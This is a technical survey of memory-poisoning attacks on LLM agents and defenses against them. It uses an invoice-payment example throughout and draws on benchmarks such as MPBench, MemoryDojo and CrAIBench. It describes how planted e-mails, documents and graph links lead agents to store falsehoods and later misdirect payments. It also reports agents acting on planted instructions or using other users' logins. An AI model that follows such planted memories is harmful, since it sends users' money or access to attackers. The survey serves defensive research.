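The experiment measured what the agent retrieved but did not count what it did next. It was also small, with handwritten records and requests. It relied on an agent that runs code it finds in documents, since that code built the poisoned store. An agent that never runs such code would be safe from this particular attack, but MPBench, without relying on such code, got false success records into the memory of both agents it tested.

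Srivastava and He propose that the agent cryptographically sign each record once the environment confirms that the task succeeded, and ignore unsigned records. They did not test this. Signing should keep out records written by strangers, but it would not keep out the agent's own record of a payment to 8842 that went through without an error.

An agent can draw too broad a rule from accurate records. Suppose the invoice agent pays several small invoices without calling the supplier, and all of them turn out fine. If it saves the rule "no call needed", it may apply that rule to an invoice for $48,200. *MemForm* (Pan, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving agents genuine experiences without enough context to show where the lesson stopped applying. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, one of six models tested, then behaved correctly on 99.4% of requests within the original conditions but on 26.7% of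 those outside them.

Filters hardly helped, because the records contained nothing false. With no defense, the misleading lesson changed the same model's behavior in 70.4% of the cases it otherwise handled correctly. A keyword filter left that figure unchanged, a model acting as judge cut it to 69.5%, and the best of the five defenses cut it to 63.8%. It seems more promising to store the lesson with its conditions: which suppliers it covers, up to what amount, and as of what date.

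### What detectors miss

An obvious defense is to scan incoming text with a prompt injection detector. MPBench tested four detectors on its cases and counted their false alarms on harmless inputs. It also compared attacks that have a visible pattern, such as a command or a repeated claim, to attacks that look like ordinary content.

| Detector | Attacks caught | False alarms | Caught: visible pattern | Caught: ordinary-looking content |
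|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38.33% | 0.33% | 51.67% | 18.34% |
| DataFilter | 23.00% | 53.33% | 28.86% | 10.74% |
| CommandSans | 52.33% | 45.00% | 68.33% | 28.34% |
| PromptArmor | 67.67% | 1.00% | 84.44% | 42.50% |

Further training on memory attacks changed PIGuard's results little. Its overall detection rate rose to 47.67%, with nearly equal rates for the two kinds of attack, but its false alarm rate also rose, to 5.33%. PromptArmor did slightly worse after it was adapted for the same purpose.

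More training would probably not solve the problem, because a false account number looks just like a true one until a program compares it with the vendor database.

*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) reports an even wider gap. The researchers attacked personal assistant agents with ordinary-looking e-mails and calendar invitations. In one scenario, an e-mail says that a colleague's address has changed, and the agent later sends that colleague's mail to the attacker. The researchers wrote each attack in two styles, one that gives orders and one that states false facts or makes polite requests. PromptArmor, running on GPT-5.4-mini, flagged 85% of the attacks that gave orders and 6% of those in the other style. DataFilter flagged no attacks in either style.

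Even the best detector raises mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose that 1 document in 1,000 is poisoned, a figure chosen only for illustration. Among 100,000 documents, 100 are poisoned, and at MPBench's rates PromptArmor catches about 68 of them. It also raises a false alarm on 1% of the 99,900 clean documents, which is 999. The chance that an alarm is real is

$$P(\text{poisoned} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.6767 \times 0.001}{0.6767 \times 0.001 + 0.01 \times 0.999} \approx 0.063$$

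or about 1 in 16, and 32 poisoned documents still get through. If every poisoned document looked like ordinary content, PromptArmor would catch only 42 or 43 of the 100, and about 1 alarm in 25 would be real. For half of the alarms to be real at the original detection rate, the false alarm rate would have to be below about 0.07%.

The 999 false alarms would take a lot of time to handle if people had to review every flagged document. They matter less if an alarm only keeps a document out of memory, because the agent can still read the document in the current session and look up the facts again later. A detector is therefore a reasonable first filter for memory, as long as nobody relies on it to catch false facts.

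### Storing less and separating sources

The simplest defense is a narrow write policy, which lists what the agent may save and excludes everything else. The invoice agent might save how a user likes reports formatted or which tasks it has not finished. It would not save bank accounts, approvals or permissions, because other systems hold the authoritative versions. A remembered account number either duplicates the entry in the vendor database or is wrong, and if the agent never stores one, nobody has to judge which.

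*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* recommends precise policies of this kind as a first step. OpenClaw's low rate for planted facts supports the advice, although the two agents differ in several ways and the study did not vary the policy alone. A rule to save "relevant or important information" leaves the decision to the model, which could save a false account number because it is relevant to paying an invoice. A program that accepts only certain kinds of entry would enforce limits more firmly than a written rule, but a bank account number could still be saved in a free-text note.

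A narrow policy loses some useful facts that have no official record. If a supplier's finance office closes early on Fridays, for example, the agent's memory may be the only place where that is written down.

Separating sources helps with facts like these. The agent can keep what it learned from strangers' documents apart from what its user said, and treat the two differently. A program outside the model must record the source based on the channel the content arrived through, never on the content, as *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) specifies. Otherwise someone could pass off a PDF as the finance department's by writing that in its text. The separation also has to happen before the agent writes a summary, because afterward one sentence may combine a stranger's claim with the user's words. Separating sources would not stop the messages in Microsoft's report, which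 come through the user's channel. For those, the assistant needs to distinguish what the user typed from what a link filled in.

### Checking an entry before saving it

A validation step checks whether the agent should store each proposed memory. Torres and colleagues tested three versions of this step on five memory systems and four models. With no defense, the agents stored about 98% of the planted content, and it changed their later behavior about 60% of the time.

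In the first version, a model judges only whether the information might be useful later. GPT-5.4-mini still admitted about 97% of the planted entries and DeepSeek-V4-Flash about 80%. False information, such as a wrong address for a colleague, can pass this check because it would be useful if it were true.

The second version gives each entry four scores between 0 and 1: the entry's usefulness $u$, its reliability $r$, how identifiable and trusted its origin is, $o$, and its type, $t$. Instructions score 1.0 for type, contact information 0.1 and plain facts 0. Two formulas combine the scores:

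$$U = 0.6u + 0.4r, \qquad V = t\,(1 - o)$$

The system stores an entry if its usefulness $U$ is above 0.4 and its vulnerability $V$ is below 0.6. For example, a note giving the account ending in 8842 might come from an untrusted e-mail with an origin score of 0.2. If the judge classifies the note as contact information, $V = 0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.08$, far below the limit. If the judge rates the note as essential but gives it the lowest reliability, $U = 0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.6$, so the system stores it. For a plain fact, $V$ is always zero, whoever sent it. The formula guards against stored instructions much more than against false facts, which may be one reason this version still admitted at least 70% of the planted entries on GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

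The third version uses a seven-item checklist: possible harm, sensitive data, trust in the source, contradictions with other memories, whether the entry contains instructions, whether anyone could verify it, and whether it has a clear future use. An entry that scores poorly on harm is rejected immediately. If an entry passes the checklist, a second model looks for signs that the text has manipulated the first. With this version, planted entries got into memory about 15% of the time on the three stronger models, but 77% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B, a small, old model. When the researchers also screened memories at recall, the share of attacks that changed the agent's behavior fell below 12% on the stronger models and to about 20% on Llama.

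The harm test would probably reject any note that changes where money goes, including a correct one. This is acceptable for bank details, because the agent can look up the correct account in the vendor database. In a simulated five-day work week, the defenses reduced the accuracy of the agents' answers only slightly. But Torres and colleagues chose the weights in the formulas by intuition. Their attackers also did not know about the defense, and an attacker who knew the checklist could write an entry to satisfy it.

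Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, compared a dozen defenses on 1,227 cases and ten models. Without a defense, poisoned memories produced the attacker's intended response in 62.55% of cases. Checking each entry for consistency before storing it cut this to 20.09%, while accuracy on clean tasks fell by less than one percentage point. The benefit depended on how the attacker had planted the falsehood:

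| Form of the planted falsehood | No defense | Consistency check before storage |
|---|---|---|
| One false entry | 45.37% | 4.77% |
| Split across several plausible entries | 51.73% | 22.54% |
| Dormant until a particular task comes up | 76.72% | 27.80% |

The check examines one entry at a time. If one note lists two accounts for a supplier and another specifies which to use for large invoices, neither looks wrong alone. A model judge at the same point cut the overall rate to 17.84%, far better than the judge tested by Pan and colleagues. But the cases differ, because a judge may notice a planted falsehood but has none to find when all the records are true.

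Another form of validation checks whether the agent's history supports the proposed memory. It is meant to catch the agent's own distortions, such as recording a plan as something already done. In *Memory Is a Derivation*, Liu and Zhao (2026) tested this check on 391 agent-written memories, 78 of which lacked support. The check accepted between 59.0% and 89.7% of the unsupported memories, depending on the checking model and the evidence it was given.

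Stricter checking also led to valid memories being rejected. When Liu and Zhao asked the checker to verify four more statements, all of them true, the share of valid memories that Gemma-4-31B accepted fell from 93.3% to 2.6%. Anyone who lengthens a checklist should therefore measure how many valid memories it rejects.

Even with a better model, this kind of check would also miss errors that are already in the history. If the PDF lists the account ending in 8842 and the agent's note repeats it, the history fully supports the note. To find the error, the check must compare the note with a source that the PDF's author does not control, such as the vendor database.

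### Quarantine and expiry dates

The validation step in *MAPLE-Guard* (2026) can allow an entry, reject it, rewrite it or quarantine it, which keeps the entry but makes it inactive. Quarantine suits doubtful entries that may turn out to be true, such as a new account number that a supplier has not yet confirmed. It also reduces the harm from false alarms, since a person can release an entry that the detector was wrong about. The disadvantage is that somebody has to review the quarantined entries, or quarantine has the same effect as deletion.

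Some systems apply a similar idea to every entry. They store the original evidence, which nobody can alter, and derive a fact from it only after validation. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, notes that this takes more storage and time, and that no benchmark yet measures how much more.

Entries also need to keep their original wording and dates, which automatic memory tools often discard. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) gave two commercial memory products, mem0 and LangMem, tentative remarks about an employee's promotion to administrator. Both products turned the remarks into confident statements in every trial, while a store that kept the original words never did.

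The same thing happened without an attacker. In one test, an employee had been an administrator but had since lost the role, and the correction never reached the memory product. An agent relying on the stored statement then granted access in 69% of requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem. When the correction came up in the same session as the original remark, both products updated the entry and the agent never granted access. The errors clearly arose because nothing in the stored statement showed how old it was, though Kwon ran only 16 requests per condition.

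An expiry date works best as a separate field, which a program can read to withhold the entry once the date has passed. If the date is in the middle of a sentence, a model may drop it when rewriting the entry. The date must also carry over to anything the agent writes based on that entry. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026), a filter that removed a withdrawn policy from an agent's recalled memories stopped the unsafe action completely. But after an agent had saved a note of its own decision under that policy, later agents took the unsafe action in 71.6% to 83.1% of runs, because the note was not itself the withdrawn policy and the filter did not remove it.

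Expiry dates mainly protect against facts that were once true. An attacker can write a confident lie with a distant date, or with none.

For the onboarding PDF, the better choice is a narrow policy that keeps the account out of memory, because the agent can find the account ending in 3310 with a single lookup. If the account were stored, a careful entry would mark it as unconfirmed and keep the end date in its own field, so the entry would be inactive by July 13.

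## How stored falsehoods resurface in later tasks

A false memory does no harm until the agent recalls it. When the supplier's invoice arrives on July 13, a retrieval program selects a few entries that seem relevant from the invoice agent's memory, and the model receives only those. How the program selects entries determines whether the June note about the account ending in 8842 reaches the model.

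### How memory systems choose what to recall

Most systems start with the same similarity search as document retrieval, often with a keyword search alongside. The five open-source systems that *MemoryDojo* compares add different structures to this:

| System | What it stores | What it recalls for a new task |
|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | One note per session, linked to related notes | Up to 5 notes, including linked neighbors |
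| Graphiti | The session text, and a graph of facts that connect people and things | Up to 10 facts from the graph, without the session text |
| Letta | A small core block, the conversation history and an archive | The whole core block every time, plus up to 5 items each from history and archive |
| Mem0 | Short facts extracted from each session | Up to 20 facts |
| Memora | Facts linked to the sessions they came from | Matching facts, often with the linked sessions |

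These structures affect whether planted text comes back. In one Memora run, the search did not return the poisoned session but did return a harmless fact linked to it, and the system followed the link. In a Graphiti run, the system had stored the planted text word for word, but the facts it returned left the text out. Letta's core block involves no search, so a falsehood there reaches the model on every task.

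### Relevant but false

None of these methods checks whether an entry is true. Similarity search measures how closely an entry's subject matches the request, so a false account number for the supplier can match as well as the true one. If an attacker words the false entry like the question, it can match better than the genuine record.

Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, measured how stored falsehoods affect later answers using LongMemEval, a standard test in which an agent answers questions from a long chat history. For each of 120 questions, a model wrote three short exchanges that stated a wrong answer in ordinary language and contained no instructions. These exchanges made up about 1.2% of the memory, but the agent's accuracy fell from 85% to 30%. A false entry ranked first for every question. The attacker knew the questions in advance, which is realistic when an agent's tasks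 are predictable, such as paying invoices.

A model is unlikely to notice such an error if the original evidence is no longer in its context. In a small qualitative test, *Don't Lose the Thread* (2026) altered entries in agents' working memory. The agents often caught changes made mid-task, but they never recovered when the altered fact dated from before a context reset. An agent that relies in July on a note from June is likewise unlikely to catch an error in it unless it looks the account up again.

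### One poisoned tool result, followed through later tasks

*MemoryDojo* tracks how one piece of planted text affects an agent's later tasks. Its 155 task sequences cover office work, travel, banking and Slack. In each run, one tool result contains the planted text, normally in the first session. The agent then does ordinary tasks, each in a fresh context, so the text can affect them only through memory. The planted text is an instruction rather than just a false fact. In the banking tasks, for example, it is meant to make the agent send $10 to a particular account.

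The main test ran GPT-5.6 Luna on the 93 sequences that stay within one domain, each 3 to 35 sessions long. A task counted as affected if the agent followed the planted text.

| System | Later tasks with planted text recalled | Acted on, once recalled | Later tasks affected | Runs with any later task affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 89.84% | 23.39% | 21.02% | 45.70% |
| Memora | 86.18% | 23.65% | 20.38% | 38.71% |
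| Letta | 64.88% | 23.59% | 15.30% | 16.67% |
| Graphiti | 33.43% | 23.21% | 7.76% | 24.73% |
| Mem0 | 56.70% | 13.93% | 7.90% | 14.52% |

The share of later tasks affected is the product of the two columns before it. For A-MEM,

$$P(\text{affected}) = P(\text{recalled}) \times P(\text{acted on} \mid \text{recalled}) = 0.8984 \times 0.2339 \approx 0.21$$

Four of the systems stored some form of the text in about 98% or more of runs, and in all four the agent acted on recalled text at almost the same rate. The differences among these four therefore come almost entirely from recall. Mem0 stored the text in only 61% of runs, perhaps because the model that extracts its facts left the instruction out.

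The last two columns show different patterns of damage in Letta and Graphiti. Few Letta runs were affected, but in those runs the agent must have followed the planted text in most later tasks, as one would expect if the text had reached the core block. Only 8% of Graphiti tasks were affected, but they were spread over a quarter of the runs, so a tester who tried one follow-up task per run would miss most of the affected runs.

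When the researchers tuned the text to each memory system, the share of affected runs rose to 71% for A-MEM, 67% for Memora, 51% for Letta, 40% for Mem0 and 30% for Graphiti. For Letta, recall rose only from 65% to 72% of later tasks, but the rate of acting on recalled text rose from 24% to 64%. Counting recalled falsehoods is a poor way to measure harm because models also differ in how often they act on them. With the same text, GPT-5.4-mini recalled it from Graphiti in 38% of later tasks but acted on it in only 0.28%.

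An agent that already has a long history is harder to affect. The researchers ran 31 sequences that mix all four domains, first with an empty memory and then with about 48 harmless conversations already loaded.

| System | Runs affected, empty memory | Runs affected, after a long history |
|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 46.77% | 31.45% |
| Memora | 60.48% | 45.16% |
| Letta | 37.90% | 0% |
| Graphiti | 25.00% | 12.90% |
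| Mem0 | 32.26% | 21.77% |

The planted text came back less often when more entries competed for a few places. The researchers suggest that in Letta the older memories influenced what the system promoted to its core block. But a long history gives little protection against a false fact about a known question. Karunanidhi's memories held histories of about 50 sessions each from the same source, and the false entries still ranked first every time because their wording matched the questions.

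### How an agent copies a falsehood back into memory

*MemoryDojo* distinguishes *persistence*, in which the agent keeps recalling the original poisoned entry, from *propagation*, in which later sessions create new entries that contain the falsehood or add it to older, harmless ones. Propagation needs no further action by the attacker. The agent recalls the planted text and acts on it, and the memory system then saves a record of the session, including the agent's messages and tool calls. The benchmark left recalled memories out of these records, so the system could not copy the old entry directly into the new one.

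In the A-MEM tasks where the agent recalled planted text, it recalled only the original entry in 60%, only later copies in 8%, and both in 32%. With tuned text, the share of these tasks involving copies rose from 40% to 63%. The record of a July payment to the account ending in 8842 would be such a copy, and deleting the June note would not remove it.

How many of an agent's unsafe decisions stay active in its memory depends on how they are saved. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* tested two ways of saving unsafe decisions that agents had made based on a withdrawn policy. Graphiti's usual processing stored only 43 of 358 decisions and marked 21 of those as superseded, while all 356 decisions written as explicit records stayed active. A company that logs every decision for its auditors should therefore keep that log out of the memory its agent searches.

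Ordinary mistakes resurface in the same way. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) examined AgentDriver, a driving agent that imitates its stored past runs. Under every rule for choosing which runs to save, it did worse than a version whose saved runs contained the correct driving path instead of the agent's own. Keeping old lessons out of the process that writes new ones does not fully solve this. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) points out that old lessons can still shape the experiences that the agent draws new ones from.

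### False memories and cryptocurrency transfers

*Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates an attack on working software in which an agent recalled a false memory and made a transfer as a result. The target was ElizaOS, a framework for agents that trade cryptocurrency and post on social media. Bots built with it managed over $25 million in total. ElizaOS kept one history for all its users and platforms and supplied it to the model as context.

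The researchers planted a false history through the chat service Discord. When a user later asked the agent on X to transfer funds, the agent sent them to the planted address. This transfer used a test network, but the same team moved real funds with a simpler attack that didn't involve memory. Marking outside text as data stopped the simpler attack but not the memory attack. The agent's genuine transfers were in the same history, so a planted entry looked like an established practice.

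The team also built CrAIBench, a set of more than 150 blockchain tasks and 500 attack cases. On the most advanced model tested, planted memories succeeded in 55.1% of cases, while instructions planted in tool results almost never succeeded. The benchmark puts the false memory directly into the context, so this figure corresponds to *MemoryDojo*'s "acted on, once recalled" column and doesn't measure how often an agent would store or recall the memory. The models tested, from GPT-4o-mini to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are much less capable than those of late 2026.

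Telling the agent to ask for confirmation before any financial transaction did not reliably help, especially when the planted memory was subtle. One sample memory is a claim that the user has already approved the action. Further training worked much better, cutting the success rate of attacks on a small Qwen model from 85.1% to 1.7% in single-step tasks. But the training examples, like the test tasks, were blockchain requests with planted memories, so the result may not carry over to other attacks.

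### When entries the agent never reads decide what it recalls

Unlike the attacks described so far, the one in *Selection Integrity for LLM Graph Memory* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) works without the falsehood itself reaching the model. A graph memory contains records, such as passages or conversation turns, and links between the people and things the records mention. HippoRAG2, one such system, starts from the names in a query, spreads a fixed amount of score along the links, and returns the records with the highest scores. The model receives these records but not the links.

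Anyone who may write to a shared graph can therefore change which of another person's genuine records the agent reads. A record $w$ from outside the selection gets in if, approximately,

$$\pi(w) + \kappa > m_k$$

where $\pi(w)$ is its present score, $\kappa$ is the score that the new links bring it, and $m_k$ is the score of the lowest record selected. In one example the gap between $\pi(w)$ and $m_k$ was 0.00076 and the new links brought 0.00079, so the wrong record entered the top five. An operator can calculate this before any attack and find out which queries are exposed. On a new graph, predictions that the researchers fixed in advance ranked the vulnerable queries almost perfectly.

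In one test, the agent had to send money to whichever of two authors was born first. A compromised agent sharing the memory added six links. These moved an unrelated but genuine passage to the top, and the agent sent the money to the wrong author. In this setting, the attack misdirected 14 of the 132 transfers that the agent had previously got right.

The damage was greater under a different ranking rule, in which Graphiti ranks facts by how often they have come up. Another speaker only had to resubmit facts the victim had already stated. This made 70% of 66 previously correct answers wrong, though no new fact reached the model. An attacker could likewise get a payment sent to a closed account by raising the supplier's old record above the current one, without inventing an account number.

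Checks that inspect only recalled text cannot detect this, because every record is genuine and comes from a trusted writer. A stricter check also dropped recalled records near suspicious links, but the attacker's links led to the victim's own records. As a result, the correct record stayed in the selection for 17% of attacked queries, compared with 50% with no defense.

Fei and colleagues instead propose a rule, applied before selection, that counts a writer's link only if it touches one of that writer's own records. In a memory shared by two speakers, this kept the correct record selected for about 59% of attacked queries, as often as deleting the attacker's links would have, without reducing recall. The rule requires the system to know who wrote every link, and a writer can still weaken a search by attaching many records to the names it starts from. The formal proof covers only the score-spreading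 method, and the tests cover two memory products. Five of the ten selection methods examined were not exposed to the attack, including Mem0's plain similarity search, so a builder whose system has several writers could choose one of those.

### Weighting memories by trust

A natural response to false memories is to rank trusted entries higher. The memory system that Karunanidhi tested, and also develops, scores each entry $m$ for a query $q$ roughly as

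$$\text{score}(m) = w_s \cdot \text{sim}(q,m) + w_t \cdot \tau(m)$$

leaving out some smaller terms. Here $\text{sim}$ is similarity and $\tau$ is a trust value based on the channel the entry came through: 0.7 for the user's own conversations and 0 for untrusted sources. A false entry from an untrusted source wins if its advantage in similarity is greater than $0.7\,w_t / w_s$.

With the product's default weights, $w_t = 0.15$ and $w_s = 0.60$, that limit is 0.175. The false entries had an advantage of 0.32, so the defense raised accuracy only from 30.0% to 31.7%. With $w_t = 0.35$ and $w_s = 0.45$, the limit is 0.544, and accuracy rose to 47.5%. But the penalty was so large that untrusted entries almost never appeared, whether true or false. When the researcher removed the attack and labeled the genuine evidence as untrusted, accuracy was 85.8% without the weighting and 4.2% with it.

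That would be a serious problem for an invoice agent, because invoice amounts come from suppliers. Karunanidhi suggests limiting the number of untrusted entries among those recalled, which would keep some of them available, but has not built or tested this. Even with such a limit, a single untrusted entry is enough to introduce a false account number. The trust value also reflects only the channel an entry came through, so an accountant's typing error would rank as trusted.

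### Answering from each source separately

Another approach is to work out an answer from each memory or document alone and compare the results. RobustRAG does this with retrieved passages and, according to *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026), can guarantee a minimum answer quality if only a limited number of passages are corrupt. A-MemGuard, which *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) uses as a baseline, has the model reason from each recalled memory in parallel and removes those that lead away from the consensus. *SMSR* (2026) instead answers several times from random subsets of the recalled memories and takes a majority vote.

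All three depend on most of the recalled material being correct. Suppose an agent recalls ten memories and answers repeatedly, each time choosing three at random and following the majority. If two of the ten are false, false memories form the majority in $8/120$ of the subsets, or about 7%. If six are false, they do so in $80/120$, or 67%, so most of the answers are likely to be false and a vote among them selects the falsehood. An attacker can cause this by adding many false entries that agree with each other, which is how the attack in *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) defeats A-MemGuard.

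A false memory can also become the majority by propagating, without a flood of false entries. By August, the invoice agent might recall the June note, a July payment and a saved procedure that all give the account ending in 8842, against a single entry for 3310, even though all three come from one PDF. Comparing memories also requires at least two of them. When Pan and colleagues adapted A-MemGuard for their benchmark, they had to skip the check whenever the agent had only one record.

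A second agent does not provide an independent check if it searches the same memory as the first. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* tested a reviewing agent that was given its own question and was not shown the first agent's proposal. The reviewer still chose the unsafe action in 341 of the 354 runs in which the first agent had chosen it.

### Honoring expiry dates

Many memory systems mark an outdated fact as invalid instead of deleting it, which preserves the history. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* used a withdrawn policy and its replacement to test whether five systems act on the mark. Graphiti, and Mem0 with one setting changed from its default, returned both policies and ranked the withdrawn one first every time. Agents took the unsafe action in 43.1% of 1,620 trials. Telling the model to disregard superseded facts reduced this only to 37.2%, because the recalled text didn't show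 which policy was superseded.

The filter described earlier stops this completely, but only if the old policy is marked as withdrawn. When the researchers supplied the two policies as ordinary text and left the systems to detect the conflict, three of the five, including Mem0, marked nothing in any of the nine scenarios. Graphiti marked the old policy in four. Zep, a product built on the same engine, marked it in six but did not pass the mark on to the application, so no filter could use it.

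The researchers also built a guard that checks the recalled entries for contradictions and withholds the older entry. An early version inferred which was older from the order of the search results. On a system that supplied no dates, it withheld the current policy and kept the revoked one, which raised the unsafe rate from 0% to 100%. The final version keeps both entries and reports the conflict when it cannot determine which is older.

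An attacker can also get a memory system to mark a true fact as expired. In Fei and colleagues' tests on Graphiti, one contradicting remark from another speaker did this to the victim's fact in 158 of 187 cases. An agent that searched only facts still marked as valid then got 64% of its previously correct answers wrong, and A-MemGuard prevented none of these errors. A memory system therefore needs to record who caused each expiry. An unverified e-mail saying that a supplier has changed banks should not be enough to expire the supplier's confirmed bank details.

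### Separating users' memories

The attack on ElizaOS passed from one user to another because all users shared a history. Large products avoid this by tying each memory to a user's account. *Isolated but Exposed* (2026) describes this arrangement in ChatGPT, Claude and Mem0. Mem0 stores all users' entries together and separates them by filtering on the user's identifier, so an application built on it has to supply the right identifier with each search.

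In *Whose Credential Is It?*, Liu and colleagues (2026) put 763 logins from 99 simulated users into one shared memory, with no attacker involved. For 84.7% of the apps that a task required, the five notes recalled included another user's login. Only splitting the memory by user removed this exposure completely. The agents used the wrong login in at most 3 of 60 runs. In a deliberately harsh test, the user's own login was missing and the memory presented someone else's as the user's. Each of the seven models then used that login in 28 to 33 of 35 runs, and the other person's account changed in 4 to 15. Some of these runs passed the benchmark's official check that the task was complete.

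Separation has two drawbacks. It can block information that people need from each other. In Fei and colleagues' two-speaker test, blocking the other speaker's entries cut the share of relevant records recalled by 17.9 percentage points. Separation also does not protect against a falsehood in the user's own documents. The onboarding PDF arrived through the company's normal channels, so the note about it is stored in the same memory as the company's genuine records. Dividing that memory by supplier would at least keep one supplier's documents from affecting payments to another.

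When people must share a memory, naming the owner in each entry helps. In So and colleagues' paired tests, this cut misuse from 92 of 305 runs to 1. Much of the misuse returned when an entry named the wrong owner, so the name should come from the authenticated login.

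## Recording where each memory came from

The owner's name is one part of an entry's *provenance*, the record of where the entry came from and what happened to it afterward. A program has to save this record with the entry, because a sentence such as "the supplier's account ends in 8842" doesn't indicate its source.

### What a provenance record holds

For the June note about that account, a full record would look like this:

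| Field | Value for the June note | What a program can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Channel | Document from outside the company | How far to trust the content |
| Author | The invoice agent | Which program or person wrote the entry |
| Time | June 8 | Whether a later correction exists |
| Scope | This supplier's invoices | Whether the entry applies to the task |
| Expiry | June 30 | Whether the entry is still in force |
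| Parent items | The onboarding PDF | What the agent had read when it wrote the entry |

Author and channel need separate fields because the agent wrote the note but an outsider supplied its content. Existing designs cover different parts of the table. *SuperLocalMemory* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a memory system that records which agent wrote an entry, how that agent was connected, how trustworthy it seemed at the time, and every later change. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) adds the parent items and a cryptographic fingerprint of the original data.

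Even a complete record shows only how the information arrived. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) says of its own memory system that "Trust denotes provenance and authorization, not factual correctness."

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* explains why the record has to outlast the session. At each time $t$, some sources are authenticated, and the paper calls this set $S_{auth,t}$. A function $\mathcal{L}$ maps each input to the sources it came from. If text from an unauthenticated document enters memory at time $t_1$, a check at a later time $t_2$ can notice this only if $\mathcal{L}$ still leads back to the document. The condition for an action $a_t$ is, in slightly shortened form,

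$$\forall x \in \mathbf{x},\ \forall s \in \mathcal{L}(x):\quad s \in S_{auth,t}\ \ \text{or}\ \ H_a(a_t) = 1$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the set of inputs that directed the action, and $H_a$ is 1 if the action serves the user's task. The second half lets an agent follow a recipe from a website when its user asks for that. But it would also allow a payment to 8842, because paying the invoice is the user's task. Similarly, the paper counts it as a violation when a recipe page tells the agent which payment card to use, but the combined formula would allow this because the purchase serves the task. A builder should therefore apply the source condition to each consequential argument separately, not to the action as a whole.

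The framework treats $\mathcal{L}$ as an ideal and does not specify how to compute it once a model has rewritten the text. Most of the designs below are attempts to approximate $\mathcal{L}$.

### Signing a false record

AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP01 Implement memory isolation and integrity controls* recommends signing sensitive memory records. When the application stores a record $m$, a key service uses a secret key $K$ to compute a short code, $\mathrm{HMAC}_K(m)$, which the application stores beside the record. On each read, the application computes the code again and compares it with the stored one. A mismatch is evidence that someone altered the record. AWS's memory service also keeps an append-only history, but it would not reveal a change made outside the service's normal process.

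This protects against someone who gets into the memory store and changes 3310 to 8842. It does nothing about the June note, because the agent wrote that note through the normal process. The service signed it on June 8, so the codes match on July 13. AWS's claim that the check "catches poisoning attempts before affected data influences decisions" is true only of attempts that alter a record after it is signed. AWS covers the validation of new entries in a separate practice.

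Ouyang and Hou used three scripted attacks to test a defense that relied on signatures alone. The defense blocked planted entries whose writer had no registered key, but it failed against a false record of past success and a summary of a hostile document, because the agent itself had signed both. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) similarly notes that tamper-evident formats for moving memory between agents can reveal that an entry changed, but not that its content is harmful.

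A signature is still useful if it covers the provenance fields as well as the text. Otherwise, someone with access to the store could change "untrusted" to "trusted" without invalidating the signature.

### Biba's rule and information-flow control

In a 1977 report for MITRE, Kenneth Biba set out the rule that, to protect reliable data in computer systems, low-integrity information must not flow into higher-integrity data. Applied to an agent's memory, this rule means that an untrusted input may never make a stored item more trusted.

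*Information-flow control* enforces such rules by attaching a label to each piece of data and tracking the labels as programs combine it. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use two integrity labels, trusted ($T$) and untrusted ($U$). Anything computed from both is untrusted:

$$T \sqcup U = U$$

A more detailed version labels each item with the set of people who could have written it. An item based on several sources gets the union of their sets, so a note based on both the vendor database and the onboarding PDF would be labeled {accounting staff, whoever wrote the PDF}. This works well with an inventory that lists who can edit each source.

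Language models make the tracking difficult because nobody can reliably tell which parts of the context influenced a given output. The cautious solution is to give the output the same label as the least trusted item in the context. Once the agent has read one e-mail from a stranger, everything it writes is labelled untrusted, and a strict policy would block every payment.

### How Fides and CaMeL apply the labels

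Fides, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, gets around this by keeping untrusted text out of the main model's context. With an invoice, it would work roughly as follows:

1. A tool fetches the e-mail. Fides stores the body in a variable, and the main model sees only the variable's name.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the body and extracts the amount into another variable, still labeled untrusted.
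3. The main model proposes a payment that refers to the variable for the amount.
4. A program outside both models checks the labels against a policy, which might allow an untrusted amount but require a trusted account.

If the main model needs information about the hidden text, the second model can return it in a restricted form, such as yes or no. This leaves an attacker little room to pass on instructions, but the answer can still be wrong.

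On AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary GPT-4o agent, and none succeeded against any tested agent that enforced the policies. But with no attack under way, the policies reduced the share of banking tasks the ordinary agent completed from 98.8% to 37.5%. Fides completed 52.5% with the policies. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy is meant to prevent. Fides did better with a stronger model, OpenAI's o1. GPT-4o and o1 are both far behind the models of late 2026, so the policies would probably reduce current agents' completion rates less.

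CaMeL, one of the defenses that Wang and colleagues tested, follows a similar design. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), it writes the agent's plan in a restricted form of Python, labels inputs by source, and checks each tool call against the labels as the plan runs. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes both CaMeL and Fides as versions of the Dual LLM pattern, in which untrusted data never reaches the model that plans. Plans fixed this way can be too rigid. Jiang and colleagues cite AgentDyn, an automated benchmark of changing tasks, on which CaMeL completed no tasks.

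Both systems protect only a single run of the agent. As Ouyang and Hou point out, Fides discards its labels when the run ends, so a note saved in one run has no label when a later run reads it. This is a gap in the implementation more than in the method, because Fides's formal model already labels the data that tools read and write. A builder could store those labels with the memory. *Flowsh* (2026), a command shell for agents, does this for files by keeping each label in the file system, where it persists across sessions.

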